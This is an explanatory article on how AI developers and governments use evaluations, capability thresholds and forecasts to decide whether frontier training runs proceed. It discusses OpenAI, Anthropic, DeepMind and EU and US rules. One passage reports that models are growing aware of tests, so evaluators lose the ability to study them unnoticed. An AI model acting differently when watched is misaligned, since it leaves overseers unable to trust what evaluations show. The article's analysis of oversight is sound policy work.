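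OpenAI signed agreements on 16 November for METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire to assess its models and safeguards during training and internal use, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months and will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not to remove findings merely because they are unfavourable. Thezvi welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised. The assessments mainly cover alignment and safeguards, not capability forecasts.

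OpenAI has also proposed thresholds that a developer could in principle forecast. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, the company called for shared safety standards. Developers would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold, with perplexity as one of the measures, as Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reported. Perplexity is another way to express the loss:

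$$\text{perplexity} = e^{L},$$

where $L$ is the average loss per token in nats. A loss of 2.0 gives a perplexity of about 7.4, and a loss of 1.9 gives about 6.7.

Small training runs predict loss better than any other quantity, so a developer could estimate before pretraining whether a model would cross a perplexity threshold. But according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that perplexity misses gains from step-by-step reasoning and is hard to compare between companies. OpenAI published perplexity values for its own models, but outsiders cannot verify them because they come from the company's internal code. Two models on the same side of a threshold based only on perplexity could also differ greatly in hacking ability.

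Anthropic went further than OpenAI in one respect, by delaying a model before its pretraining. Its chief executive announced the delay in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). Anthropic moved the start from November to January 2027 to improve the protection of its weights and the alignment of its models, and it will wait longer if progress by then is insufficient, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). Anthropic based the delay on the state of its safeguards rather than a predicted score. The delay was voluntary, and nobody outside the company could have required it.

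Anthropic's written policy is less strict than this decision. Version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in force since February 2026, relies on safety roadmaps and risk reports. Semafor reported at the time that this version dropped an earlier pledge to pause development if safeguards were inadequate, and that Anthropic would no longer pause without a significant lead over a competitor. A forecast of danger would therefore not necessarily stop a training run.

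Google DeepMind sets warning levels below some of its critical capability levels to leave a margin in its tests. When a model reaches a warning level, the company has time to prepare before a successor becomes dangerous. Testing for these levels requires an existing model, but a developer could also forecast when a future model will reach them.

### What governments require

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI comes closest to requiring forecasts. Developers can sign it to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The 2025 text asks signatories to estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier their models have already reached. They can give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and must explain their assumptions. They must also choose points in a model's life at which to run lighter tests. The estimates go to the EU's AI Office, and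 the public may see only a summary. Because the estimates cover when a company will reach a tier, they are less specific than a forecast for a particular training run.

OpenAI's framework for complying with Californian and European rules covers models it has released and, for some risks, models it uses internally, but not models it has yet to train. OpenAI promises to consider updating its reports on its most capable models at least every six months, and sooner if post-training changes their abilities, according to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*. In the worked example, the horizon grows from 12 hours to 34 hours in six months.

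American agencies published voluntary practices in October 2026. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, these advise companies to start or resume a training run only if senior leaders are satisfied with the level of risk, and to have outside auditors assess the controls. UK AISI is also developing best practice without seeking to impose it, but its *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) warns that risks now emerge during development itself. As of September, no law required outside evaluation, according to NPR, and the EU's AI Act only recommended it.

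OpenAI and Anthropic both want stricter laws. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) called on OpenAI's behalf for mandatory national safety requirements based on capability. According to Mynavi News, Amodei's proposal would make companies assess the risks when they start training a new frontier model, and let authorities block training that does not meet safety standards suited to the model's abilities. It would also require companies to wait about 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next one. A risk assessment at the start of training would have to include some forecast of capability, because there would be no model to test.

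### Whether uncertain forecasts should stop a run

The main objection to using forecasts in this way is that they are too uncertain. If reasonable trends give anything from 23 to 49 hours, a developer can choose whichever trend permits the run. Tests are more reliable but slow, and an OpenAI researcher quoted by NPR warns that models are becoming so aware of tests that evaluators are losing the ability to study them without being noticed. Safety cases have difficulties too. Long (2026) notes in *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem* that engineers normally begin by defining a system's boundary and operating conditions, and argues that applying such methods to highly capable AI raises unsolved scientific problems.

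METR drew the opposite conclusion from uncertainty. Because its tests were imprecise and a developer could pause to gather more information, it recommended very conservative limits. A simple calculation supports this. If a delay costs $F$, an unprotected dangerous model costs $M$ on average, and the delay would prevent that harm, then waiting is worthwhile when

$$p > \frac{F}{M},$$

where $p$ is the probability of passing the limit. If the harm costs 25 times as much as the delay, the developer should wait whenever $p$ is above 4 per cent. All three trends in the example meet that condition, so the choice between them no longer matters. If the harm costs only twice as much, the developer should wait only above 50 per cent, and without the elicitation gap just the fastest trend qualifies. People who seem to disagree about a forecast may therefore really disagree about the costs.

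Larger margins can also become impractical. If forecast errors had a standard deviation of one doubling instead of half a doubling, the expected horizon would have to be below 13 hours to keep the chance of passing 40 hours to 5 per cent. The present model's horizon is already 12 hours, so the rule would forbid almost any progress, and a company under commercial pressure would probably abandon it. Amodei considers even a six-week delay substantial, because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. According to The Decoder, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lets the company adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable protection, provided this does not increase the overall risk.

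There is therefore a stronger case for building safeguards early than for cancelling a run. If the forecast was too high, a company that built safeguards early will probably need them for a later model anyway, while one that cancelled the run has lost a useful and harmless model.

A developer that reaches a limit may reasonably pause to build better tests, and METR expected this to happen often. But the developer would then be replacing the test whose result required it to stop, and METR warned that companies would have the motive and opportunity to design the new test to give the result they wanted. A developer can reduce this temptation by giving outside evaluators, before the run starts, its forecast, the trend behind it, the limit, and the action it will take if a test result exceeds that limit.
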